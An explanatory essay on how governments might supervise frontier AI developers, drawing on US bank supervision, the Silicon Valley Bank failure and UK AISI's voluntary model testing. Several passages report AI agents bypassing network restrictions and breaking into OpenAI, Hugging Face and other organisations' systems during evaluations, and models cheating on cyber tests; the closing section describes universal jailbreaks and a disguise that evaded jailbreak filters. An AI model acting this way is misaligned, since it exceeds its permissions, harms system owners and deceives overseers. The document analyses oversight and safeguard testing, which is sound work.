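# Requests and orders: how supervisors can steer frontier AI developers

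## What a supervisor of AI developers can do

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Government officials who want a developer to change what it is doing can try to influence its decision by asking questions, issuing guidance, publishing their findings or making a request. They can also compel the change with a legal order. Bank regulators have long used both methods, and oversight that lets officials choose between them is called supervision.

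Supervision gives officials access to a company's non-public information and discretion over how to act on what they learn. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills traces both to the oversight of banks. Bank supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview staff at every level and look at new products before customers do, all without first opening a formal investigation. They may then offer informal advice, demand a change, delay a launch or start enforcement proceedings. Officials need discretion to act on what they see, and without access they would be guessing about which response to choose.

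Some public bodies that deal with AI developers do not fit this definition. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for instance, tests frontier models because the developers agree to it, so it is a supervisor only in a loose sense. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

### What there is to steer

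Officials can intervene at several points in the life of a model. The earliest is the training run, the long computation that produces the model, which a company could postpone, shrink or interrupt for tests. Next comes internal use, when the company's own staff and automated agents work with a model that no customer has seen. Officials can also seek changes to the safeguards: the refusals that engineers train into a model, the filters that screen prompts and answers, and the defences against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past these safeguards. They can try to influence the release date and the list of first customers. After release, they can still influence access if the developer runs the model on computers it controls, because it can then cut off a user, a country or everybody. A developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work,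 cannot cut off access in this way.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a model's release, where public debate tends to focus, as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, the company has already decided which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Between May and July 2026, they report, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A supervisor whose powers began at release could not have acted on these incidents.

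### Rules, licences and lawsuits

Governments have other ways to regulate a dangerous industry, and supervision is easier to understand beside them.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol, with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Rules give companies certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but someone has to judge whether each company is meeting them. The paper therefore recommends that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and move towards rules as knowledge improves.

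Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven stated assumptions. The most important one for supervision is that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since an official may well see that a safety test was poor without being able to specify a good one. But Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer a regime with more rules.

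Under licensing, a company must get the government's approval before it can go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, describe "approval regulation", the system used for medicines, in which a company must run experiments that meet a minimum standard and permission to sell depends at least partly on the results. They doubt that a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that developers all build models in much the same steps, so a regulator could place checkpoints between them. Either way, the regulator approves a product at set moments, whereas a supervisor keeps watching the company between those moments. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise want the law to cover large developers as companies instead of particular models or uses.

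The two approaches can also work together. In Wills's scheme, the legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. This is effectively a licence whose main condition is supervision.

Under liability law, a court awards damages after the harm has occurred if the claimant can show what caused it. The prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful. Wills thinks this is a weak protection against risks to society at large, such as the misuse of a model for weapons development. It is even weaker where the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

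### The tools in order of legal force

Questions and meetings have the least legal force, but they can still have an effect. In 2023 several US developers made voluntary safety commitments after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House, as Schuett and colleagues note. Guidance goes further, because officials commit in writing to a reading of the law or a view of good practice, as the European Commission did in its guidelines on AI models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident was drafted with AI systems in mind rather than models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that under this definition the Hugging Face intrusion might not have to be reported, since it damaged no physical property. The Commission recognised the mismatch in its guidelines, and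 developers have reason to read them carefully because the Commission also enforces the Act.

Officials can also publish what they find and let customers, investors and legislators react. On 21 September 2026, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly did this in a brief on the OpenAI incident, warning that containing it gives no assurance of controlling more capable systems. The panel has no supervisory mandate, but a supervisor can use the same method. Officials can also make a more targeted, informal request, asking one company to do one thing without legally requiring it. In 2026, such a request from the US government to OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model.

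Legal compulsion begins with the binding information request, a demand for documents or answers that a company may not refuse. The AI Act gives the Commission this power over providers of general-purpose models and lets it fine those that withhold information or mislead it. Under the Act, a provider in talks with the Commission about a systemic risk can also offer to take certain measures, and the Commission can then issue a decision that makes them legally binding.

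An order to modify or delay a model gives the developer less choice. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and in April it gave OpenAI a list of changes required for the service to return, including a privacy notice and an age check. Orders to restrict or withdraw a model go further by ending access for some or all users, as the US order of 2026 did when it took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

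American officials have no general supervisory statute for such steps, so they must look to powers that Congress granted for other purposes. LawAI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identified the Defense Production Act and the export-control regulations as promising, but said that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation. TechTarget reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order certain powerful systems to be throttled, suspended or shut down.

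The last measure is revoking a licence, which ends a company's permission to carry on an activity. In Europe and the United States, this power has only been proposed for frontier AI. Wills would reserve revocation for extreme cases. The campaign group ControlAI wants several kinds of licence, including one for firms that build applications on an already licensed model.

Wills instead ranks the tools by severity, from informal guidance through required changes and delayed launches to serious enforcement. To keep its response proportionate, a supervisor starts with mild measures and goes further only if needed. This order does not always match a ranking by legal force.

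### Direct and indirect intervention

An indirect intervention, such as a request, changes what the company knows or expects but leaves the decision with the company. A direct intervention, such as an order, legally binds the company to do, or not do, a specified thing. The two can be told apart by the legal consequences of refusing. A company that ignores an order faces whatever penalty the law attaches, while ignoring a request has no consequence in itself.

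An indirect intervention can hurt a developer more than a direct one. A direct order to add a privacy notice may take a few weeks of a product team's time. An indirect request to hold back a flagship model can cost the company revenue every day that it lasts, while competitors catch up. But refusing may look even worse if the same government buys the company's products, controls its exports or is drafting the next law, so a hint from an official in that position can have more influence than many orders do.

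Legal force still matters because it determines what the company can do about the pressure. A court can examine an order because it has an author, a text and a legal basis, but a telephone call may have none of these. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. The framework completed the work required by a June executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing and provides for a government preview of new models lasting up to 30 days. The arrangement is indirect by the legal test, but while the text stays private, it is hard for outsiders to judge how free a developer is to decline.

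Some tools are partly direct and partly indirect. A binding information request forces a company to hand over its test results but lets it carry on with the model as before. The company also learns what worries officials, who may find grounds for an order in its answers. Compulsory testing can work the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework under which developers would have to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute argues that such a check would be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allows.

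Purchasing conditions are harder to classify. When a government says it will buy only models with certain properties, the condition is indirect because developers can forgo the sale, but its terms bind any company that signs the contract. A developer that refuses can lose large sums, and the damage may spread to its business with other customers. The Pentagon used the state's position as a buyer in this way when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which shows how much pressure a government can apply without ordering a change to a model.

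### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills's argument starts from uncertainty about AI, which changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be obsolete. The companies know far more than the government does, including about capabilities they have not announced. Some of the possible harms are very large, but Wills concedes that the most serious risks are still speculative, which makes heavy restrictions hard to justify in advance. A supervisor can learn more before tightening restrictions. He notes that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where private firms also have more expertise than the state.

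A supervisor can get to know frontier AI developers well because there are few of them. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) names four in its abstract: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A public agency could not study thousands of firms that closely.

He expects supervisors to start modestly, by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another to raise the standard of the weakest. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment or require changes. They could also stagger releases, so that institutions that public safety depends on have time to adapt before a new capability is widespread.

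The 2026 incidents support the part of this argument about private knowledge. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Outsiders could hardly have found these cases. But OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May and understood it only after an audit in July. A supervisor who read the company's files in June would have found the same misunderstanding in them. Access therefore helps most when officials can also insist that someone re-examine the evidence.

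Wills does not recommend supervision for every industry. His article sets three conditions for using it:

- no other approach to regulation can achieve the objective;
- the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion;
- supervision could in fact achieve it.

The first is the most demanding because it requires rules, licences and liability all to fall short, which supporters of approval regulation would dispute. The second requires comparing a speculative catastrophe with the familiar danger of giving officials too much latitude. Wills favours supervision partly because it can stay light until the evidence is stronger. Whether the third holds depends on staff and budgets that most governments have yet to provide.

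### Objections

Discretion is in tension with the rule of law. If an official may decide case by case, two companies can do the same thing and be treated differently because of bias, caprice or politics. Wills concedes this but answers that much depends on how the legislature designs the regime and whom the agency hires. This answer is rather thin. Good design can mean written reasons, appeals and a narrow mandate, but each of these removes some of the speed and flexibility that make supervision attractive.

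Flexibility can also leave companies unsure what would count as compliance. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with this. That seems fair for firms of this size, but it would be much less so for a start-up that had just crossed a computing threshold.

Supervisors can overreach by being too zealous and holding up useful products, or by letting their remit grow until an agency set up to prevent catastrophes is handling every complaint about AI. Wills would confine supervision to the developers of the most capable systems and to the gravest risks, and leave the rest to other regulators. He also worries about the opposite failure, capture, in which supervisors drift towards the interests or outlook of the companies they oversee. This worries him especially because those companies can pay far higher salaries.

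An agency that holds developers' secrets could also leak them, and it becomes a target for spies and thieves. Wills asks for strong protection against both accidents and attacks. Officials could reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking copies.

Other critics accept the need for outside checks but doubt that the state should carry them out. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the government sets the safety outcomes and licenses private verification organisations, which compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield calls her version "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who likens the arrangement to bank supervision, calls his "private governance". These schemes address the shortage of expertise in government, but verifiers competing for clients have a reason to be lenient, so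 somebody still has to supervise them.

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that regulating how people apply AI within one country is broadly feasible, but that structural constraints weaken the usual regulatory methods when they are applied to the development of ever more capable systems at a global frontier. This is a difficulty for all of the designs above, because a national supervisor can learn a great deal about the developers in its jurisdiction and still have no power over a competitor abroad.

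## Bank supervision: how findings, requests and orders work together

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, oversees bank holding companies and some banks with state charters. Their front-line staff, called examiners, usually start by asking questions, writing down what they think is wrong and grading the bank. If that fails, they turn to agreements and orders.

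Rules alone are not enough to keep banks safe because nobody can directly measure the risk that a bank will fail. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Fed governor, explains that regulators instead set minimum levels for things they can measure. These include capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank can use to repay depositors. Tarullo gives the example of an early international rule that required banks to hold capital against credit lines longer than a year but not against shorter ones. Banks responded by writing many lines that ran for just under a year. They obeyed the rule but took more risk than its drafters had intended. Supervisors noticed this, but the public could not have seen it.

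### From a question to a public order

The mildest step an examiner can take is to ask a question, either in a routine meeting or through a request for files. The bank has to answer because the agencies have a legal right to examine its records and obstructing an examination is a federal crime. But, as with any binding information request, a bank that answers fully can carry on as before, even if the examiner dislikes the answer.

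If the examiners see a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written notice that the bank should correct it. The Fed also has a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention". Neither is an order. Tarullo describes MRAs as routine and says they carry no immediate consequences. If the bank doesn't address the problem, supervisors can lower its rating, start a more formal action, or both.

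Examiners normally rate a bank once a year. Under the CAMELS system, they grade its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, and give it an overall grade on the same scale. The Fed separately rates holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A rating has legal effects even though it is not an order. A poorly rated bank pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. If its overall grade is worse than 2, it also loses the "well managed" status that a commercial bank needs to share an owner with an investment bank. Supervisors will expect the bank to produce a plan for improvement, and will probably take stronger action if it does not.

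The next step is a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement between the bank and its supervisors that the public does not see. The Federal Reserve classes it as an informal enforcement action. If a large holding company gets a "deficient" grade on any of the three components, supervisors are expected to take such an action unless there is a good reason not to. A court will not enforce an MOU, but a bank that breaks one gives the agency written grounds for an order.

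Orders bind the bank, and a federal court can enforce them. Since 1966 the agencies have been able to issue cease-and-desist orders against "unsafe or unsound" practices and remove bank officials, and in 1978 Congress added fines. The agencies normally publish their final orders, so customers and investors learn of the problem. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which would force most banks to close.

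### The teams at the largest banks

The Fed assigns a dedicated team to each of the eight American banks whose failure would most endanger the world's financial system, among them JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. In 2014 each team had 15 to 20 people who worked on no other bank. They read the bank's internal risk reports and meet its managers throughout the year, so they can ask about something new without waiting for a scheduled examination. They also take part in "horizontal" examinations, in which supervisors study the same question at several banks and compare the answers.

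A committee of senior staff coordinates the eight teams. Its members include economists and market specialists from elsewhere in the Fed, who may spot a danger that no single team would see. Tarullo thinks the arrangement also makes it safer for examiners to raise a tentative concern, because they can discuss it with colleagues before anyone takes it to the bank. But some of the staff he spoke to suggested that the programme had become rigid. He also sees no realistic way to find enough skilled people to supervise thousands of other banks this way.

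Smaller banks get much less attention. For banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, the Fed names one official as the main point of contact and combines monitoring with examinations at set times.

### Why a bank obeys a finding that is not an order

Banks usually do what supervisors ask, according to Tarullo, even though most of the communication has no legal force. The examiner who wrote a finding will help decide the bank's next rating. The agency may also have to approve the bank's next merger or new branch, and it can withhold approval if it doubts the bank's management. Tarullo observes that banks can become much more diligent about old complaints when a merger is pending, since a delay could ruin the deal.

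Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described the general idea in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the tip, loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and comes back down when it starts cooperating. The layers narrow because the regulator should need the harsher ones less often. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the harsh sanctions make persuasion work, provided that companies believe the regulator would use them. A regulator that punishes first loses the goodwill of companies that would have cooperated anyway, but less scrupulous companies will ignore one that can only persuade.

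The bank's side of this can be put as a simple calculation. A company complies when the cost of complying is less than the probability of escalation multiplied by the extra loss that an order would bring:

*cost of complying < probability of escalation × extra loss from an order*

In a hypothetical case, fixing a problem would cost a bank $20 million, and an order would leave it $200 million worse off than if the examiners had let the matter drop. The bank complies only if its managers believe the chance of an order is above 10 percent (20 divided by 200). If they put the chance at 5 percent, the expected cost of ignoring the finding is $10 million, half the cost of the repair. At 25 percent it rises to $50 million, and the repair becomes the cheaper choice.

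Escalation usually depends on several things happening in turn. An order might require that examiners notice the bank has done nothing, that their superiors approve stronger action, and that the action survive objections from lawyers and other agencies. If each step has an even chance, the probability of an order is 12.5 percent, which is just enough to make the bank comply. If the superiors approve only one case in four, the probability drops to 6.25 percent and the bank does better by waiting, even though the examiners' finding is the same.

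Even a weak threat may produce a lot of compliance. If the same 200-million-dollar order has a probability of only 2 percent, it makes sense for the bank to fix any fault that would cost less than 4 million dollars to correct. Supervisors would see the bank correct many small faults and might conclude that their findings work, although the bank would be ignoring those that are expensive to fix.

Making an order more severe does not always help, because officials may be less willing to use it. Tarullo, drawing on a history of supervision by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, gives the example of the nineteenth-century Comptroller of the Currency, who could demand that a bank behave more prudently. If the bank refused, his only legal response was to close it, and he could do that only if it had also broken the banking statute. Closing a bank over a modest breach would have deprived local borrowers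 of credit, so he often let breaches pass. Congress later added fines and orders, which gave supervisors threats they could plausibly carry out.

Political pressure can also lower the probability. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. Within a few years more than 500 banks had failed, many after heavy losses on such loans. Tarullo argues that supervisors face this pressure whenever the economy is doing well, because most people want credit now and few worry about a crisis that may be years away.

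Banks can also find out when an agency's senior officials have overruled its examiners, and may then resist or ignore the examiners' next request. Examiners know this, so they avoid proposing actions that their superiors might reject.

The calculation leaves out cases where managers fix a problem simply because the examiner has convinced them it is real, and cases where they want to fix it but lack the people or systems. It also assumes that examiners have found the right problem, and their failure to do so was a large part of what went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank.

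### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups in California and quadrupled in size within a few years. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 percent across the industry. It had invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of 1.8 billion dollars and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than 40 billion dollars the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

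The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB jointly with California's state regulator. After SVB failed, the Fed had staff from outside the SVB team review the supervision, and it published letters to the bank that are normally confidential. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review warns that the staff wrote with hindsight and had less than seven weeks. But they could read internal messages and interview the people involved, so the review is an unusually full record of how supervisors escalate.

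The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to SVB since 2019. When the bank closed, 31 were still open, including 12 in the urgent category. Six, issued in November 2021, concerned liquidity. Only one concerned how the bank modelled interest-rate risk, and supervisors had issued it less than four months before the failure. About half of the open findings dealt with computer systems, data security and outside suppliers.

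The escalation went as follows:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | SVB moves into the Fed's stricter programme for large banks. |
| May 2021 | The previous team rates the bank "satisfactory" overall. |
| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity. It considers a "deficient" grade for governance but decides to wait. |
| May 2022 | Supervisors issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit. |
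| August 2022 | They grade governance "deficient" and plan an MOU. |
| December 2022 | The team warns senior officials that customers have withdrawn a net 49 billion dollars during the year. |
| March 2023 | The bank fails while the MOU is still a draft. |

In the sixteen months between the liquidity findings and the failure, supervisors did not complete even an informal agreement, though they had spent nearly seven months drafting one.

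Part of the delay came from the change of teams. The Fed had no defined plan for moving SVB from one programme to the other, so it began building the new team only after the move. The new examiners then hesitated to call the bank's governance deficient a few months after their predecessors had called it satisfactory.

Staff also told the reviewers that the culture had changed after 2018, and that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. No formal policy required this, and the Fed admits that the effect of this pressure on SVB is difficult to judge. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls the conclusions about weakened supervision the most interesting in the review and the most nebulous. Some caution is sensible because Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the review, was in effect criticising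 his predecessor's policies. Tarullo points out that the failings at SVB and two other banks that collapsed that spring lasted through both Republican and Democratic leadership.

One episode does support the staff's account. In 2021 the staff told SVB to expect an MOU about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. This gave the bank direct evidence that a warning from its examiners might lead to nothing.

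The procedure was slow as well. The San Francisco Fed, two divisions of the Fed's Board in Washington and the state regulator all helped draft the 2022 MOU, and some of them wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. Supervisors were also short of staff. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent while the Fed's supervisory workforce shrank by 3 percent. The San Francisco Fed had approval for a team of 20 but had filled only 15 posts by December 2022.

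SVB had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. According to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*, supervisors decided not to cite the bank for this because it was looking for one. That would be reasonable at a healthy bank, but SVB was losing deposits at the time.

Barr concluded in his covering letter (Federal Reserve, 2023) that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". This is true, but more forceful action may not have saved the bank. Tarullo finds that supervisors focused on how SVB managed its liquidity risk and paid little attention to how much liquidity it had. When the bank's own models gave worrying results, its managers changed the assumptions instead of the bank's practices, and supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. An MOU in early 2022 might have produced better committees and plans while the bank's bonds kept losing value.

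One possible remedy is to make some escalation automatic. Under "prompt corrective action", supervisors must already step in as a bank's capital falls. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers other than capital. They considered the idea but did not add any. SVB did not set off the capital triggers because its reported capital stayed well above the minimum, as accounting rules let it leave out most of the losses on its bonds. A trigger based on uninsured deposits, for example, would have made a response more likely without requiring anybody to win an argument inside the Fed. But banks would learn to stay just short of the trigger, as they did with the one-year credit lines.

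### Trivial findings and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Banks tend to make the opposite complaint, that supervisors interfere too much and over the wrong things. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a representative of the largest banks' trade association compared examination to management consulting. He wanted examiners to concentrate on core financial risks like those that brought down SVB, and he did not think tougher supervision or more rules would achieve this.

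Secrecy makes the complaint more serious. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) note in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* that supervisors have used their discretion mostly in secret, and with few restrictions, for more than 160 years. They quote Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor at the Fed, who said that discretionary supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". The legal scholar Jeremy Kress, however, has accused the agencies of waging a "war on supervision" during the first Trump administration. Secrecy has a purpose, because news of a serious finding could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Tarullo doubts that publishing more would help much, because supervisors might respond by putting less in writing.

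Tarullo accepts that many findings are trivial, and his explanation also accounts for missed dangers. An agency's leaders cannot watch every examiner, so they set priorities, which grow over time into a long checklist. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism and may issue an MRA over a minor fault to show that the work is getting done. One who leaves the list to follow up an unfamiliar risk takes time away from the official priorities and may get no support. Tarullo has raised this with many supervisors over the years. They generally replied that the bank they supervised was unlikely to fail, whereas displeasing their superiors would hurt their careers immediately. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal, but it fits SVB, where supervisors had many open findings on computer security and only one on interest-rate risk.

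Since 2025 the agencies have moved towards the banks' view. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule on MRAs and "unsafe or unsound" practices that would focus supervisors on material risks to a bank's finances. The Fed did not join the proposal, but Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has said that the Fed's policies follow the same standard and give less weight to processes and documentation. In November 2025 the Fed changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. In April 2026 it began requiring specific approval for horizontal examinations. It has also announced a 30 percent cut in its supervisory staff.

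If these standards had applied in 2022, the urgent findings about SVB's board and internal audit would have been harder to justify, and the "deficient" grade for governance would have had less effect. Supporters of the changes could argue that examiners with fewer such findings to pursue might have had more time to look at the bonds, but the bank's financial position was visible to analysts and investors and still did not alarm supervisors enough. Tarullo calls the focus on material financial risks "badly misguided". He points out that the processes now receiving less attention may include checks on the models banks use to estimate their losses. At SVB, a change to the assumptions in such models was one of the clearest warning signs.

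The case for narrowing is stronger when a finding concerns the form of a bank's procedures. Tarullo agrees that examiners sometimes insist on a supposed best practice when the bank's own method works just as well. He wants examiners to judge the results and let the bank design its own procedures.

It will take years to learn which side is right. A bank that gets an unreasonable finding knows at once and can complain to the agency or to Congress, but the public learns that supervisors were too lenient only when something fails. Agency leaders may also be less able to resist political pressure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to cover the FDIC and the OCC, although it may not cover the Fed.

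### Capture

Wills worries about both material and cultural capture. Material capture works through money, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank in the hope of a well-paid job there. In cultural capture, examiners who spend their days with bankers come to share the bankers' assumptions and find it awkward to challenge them, even without a bribe or job offer.

Tarullo believes that both affect some individuals but doubts that they explain much. A bank that hires a former examiner probably wants somebody rigorous, so a reputation for softness may not help an examiner get the job. He cites research by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, who concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly for their knowledge of the rules rather than to reward leniency. This is some evidence against the idea that examiners trade leniency for jobs, but it does not rule out cultural capture, which would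 be much harder to detect in employment records.

The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s suggests another motive for leniency. Edward Kane argued that officials kept insolvent lenders open because closing them would have exposed the officials' failures, and because many hoped to leave for better jobs with their reputations intact. Losses to taxpayers grew in the meantime. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring an agency's inspector general to investigate whenever a bank failure causes a material loss to the insurance fund. Examiners therefore know that an inspector general may criticise their leniency, but only after a bank has failed.

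Wills lists other remedies from banking and nuclear power. They include:

- moving supervisors to a different institution at least every five years;
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised;
- doing less of the work on the company's premises;
- using more horizontal examinations;
- dividing responsibility between several agencies;
- having outsiders review the supervisors' work.

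The supervision of SVB shows that some of these measures have drawbacks. Rotation brings in people who can look at a bank afresh, but SVB's new team needed time to understand the bank and was reluctant to contradict the old team. Having two supervisors makes it harder for a bank to win over both, but it also meant that the draft MOU needed another round of review. Peer review is not always reliable either. In 2022, Board staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "strong", but they had also taken part in that supervision, which the Federal Reserve now recognises as a potential conflict.

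Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information the regulator has and the right to sue a company themselves. This would make it harder for officials to quietly agree to go easy on a company, but it would be hard to combine with the confidentiality that bank supervision relies on.

### What carries over to AI developers

The case for watching a bank from the inside also applies to an AI developer, partly because risks can change quickly in both industries. Tarullo explains that a bank can shift money from one kind of lending to another almost at once. A developer can similarly move computing power between projects. Frontier developers are also few enough for each to have its own team of supervisors.

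Banking and frontier AI differ most in how well anyone can measure the danger. Capital and liquidity ratios are imperfect, but an examiner could compare SVB's uninsured deposits with those of other banks and see that SVB was an extreme case. There is no agreed equivalent for how close a model is to causing a disaster. An AI supervisor would therefore have to write many findings about process, such as whether a safety test was thorough or who could overrule its result. Banks object most to findings of this kind, and a developer could easily dismiss them as matters of opinion.

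Banking rules also reflect a decision about how much risk society will accept in exchange for more lending. In Tarullo's view, the supervisor's job is mainly to stop banks from undermining that decision. Without such rules, supervisors have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept, as they did for banks in the 1960s. AI supervisors would have to do this from the start, and a developer would have good reason to ask who had authorised them.

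Staffing would also be harder for an AI agency. In 2022 the Federal Reserve System had about 3,700 supervisory staff, an established way of training them, and funding that did not depend on annual votes in Congress, yet it could not fill its team supervising SVB. An AI agency would have to compete for people with some of the best-paying companies in the world. An industry body like those in finance might be able to offer higher salaries, but it would be closer to the companies it oversees.

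The comparison with banks is weakest on legal backing. A bank needs a charter and deposit insurance, and often needs approval for a merger, so its supervisors have many ways to penalise a refusal. In the United States, a developer does not need a general licence to train or release a model, and no official gives it a rating with legal consequences. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer, could come to know it as well as a dedicated supervisory team knows a bank, but they would have no power to escalate. Officials who can only make a request or take a model off the market are in much the same position as the nineteenth-century Comptroller.

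The calculation is also less favourable to the supervisor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that delaying a model would cost a developer 150 million dollars and an order would cost it 200 million. The developer would comply only if it believed the chance of an order was above 75 percent. The supervisor would also have less time, since a developer could replace its best model more than once in the sixteen months that supervisors spent on SVB's liquidity problems.

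A legislature could strengthen requests without giving officials the power to shut models down. In 1999, when Congress allowed commercial and investment banks to share an owner, it made a good supervisory rating one of the conditions. It could similarly require an AI developer with a poor assessment to do extra testing before its next release. The developer would then have a reason to take a finding seriously long before anyone threatened it with an order.

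## Influence without legal power: the UK AI Security Institute and voluntary pledges

UK AISI receives access to advanced models under voluntary agreements, Country News reports. It cannot fine a developer, demand its documents or hold back a model. A developer that ignores UK AISI risks bad publicity at most, unlike a bank that ignores its examiner. OpenAI and Anthropic have still changed their safeguards after its tests, and in the autumn of 2026 both companies promised other outsiders much deeper access.

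### How the institute works

In February 2024, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that it had begun testing models before their release. It says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute run two main kinds of test. In a capability test, they measure what a model could do for an attacker, so they work with the developer's filters switched off. In a safeguard test, they try to get past the filters and the model's refusals. They report any weakness privately to the developer, the developer's engineers try to fix it, and the testers attack the new version.

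The developers give testers a good deal of help. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual protections, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave British and American testers live scores from its filters, which let them see how close each attempt had come to succeeding. This help makes testing faster, but a successful attack is then weaker evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do, as OpenAI notes about its own results.

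UK AISI publishes some of its findings, usually on its website. In July 2026, for example, it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also tests models with public weights, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, for which it does not need the developer's cooperation. For the leading closed models, however, it depends on the company for nearly everything.

### Three cases in which developers changed their safeguards

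In May 2025 UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. These included universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many kinds of forbidden requests, and gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

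OpenAI changed the configuration, corrected parts of its policy enforcement and trained some of its filters further. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal attacks near the end of testing, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings along the way, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

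Anthropic made a more fundamental change. British and American testers examined several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, including a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that disguise. Anthropic does not say which findings came from the British team.

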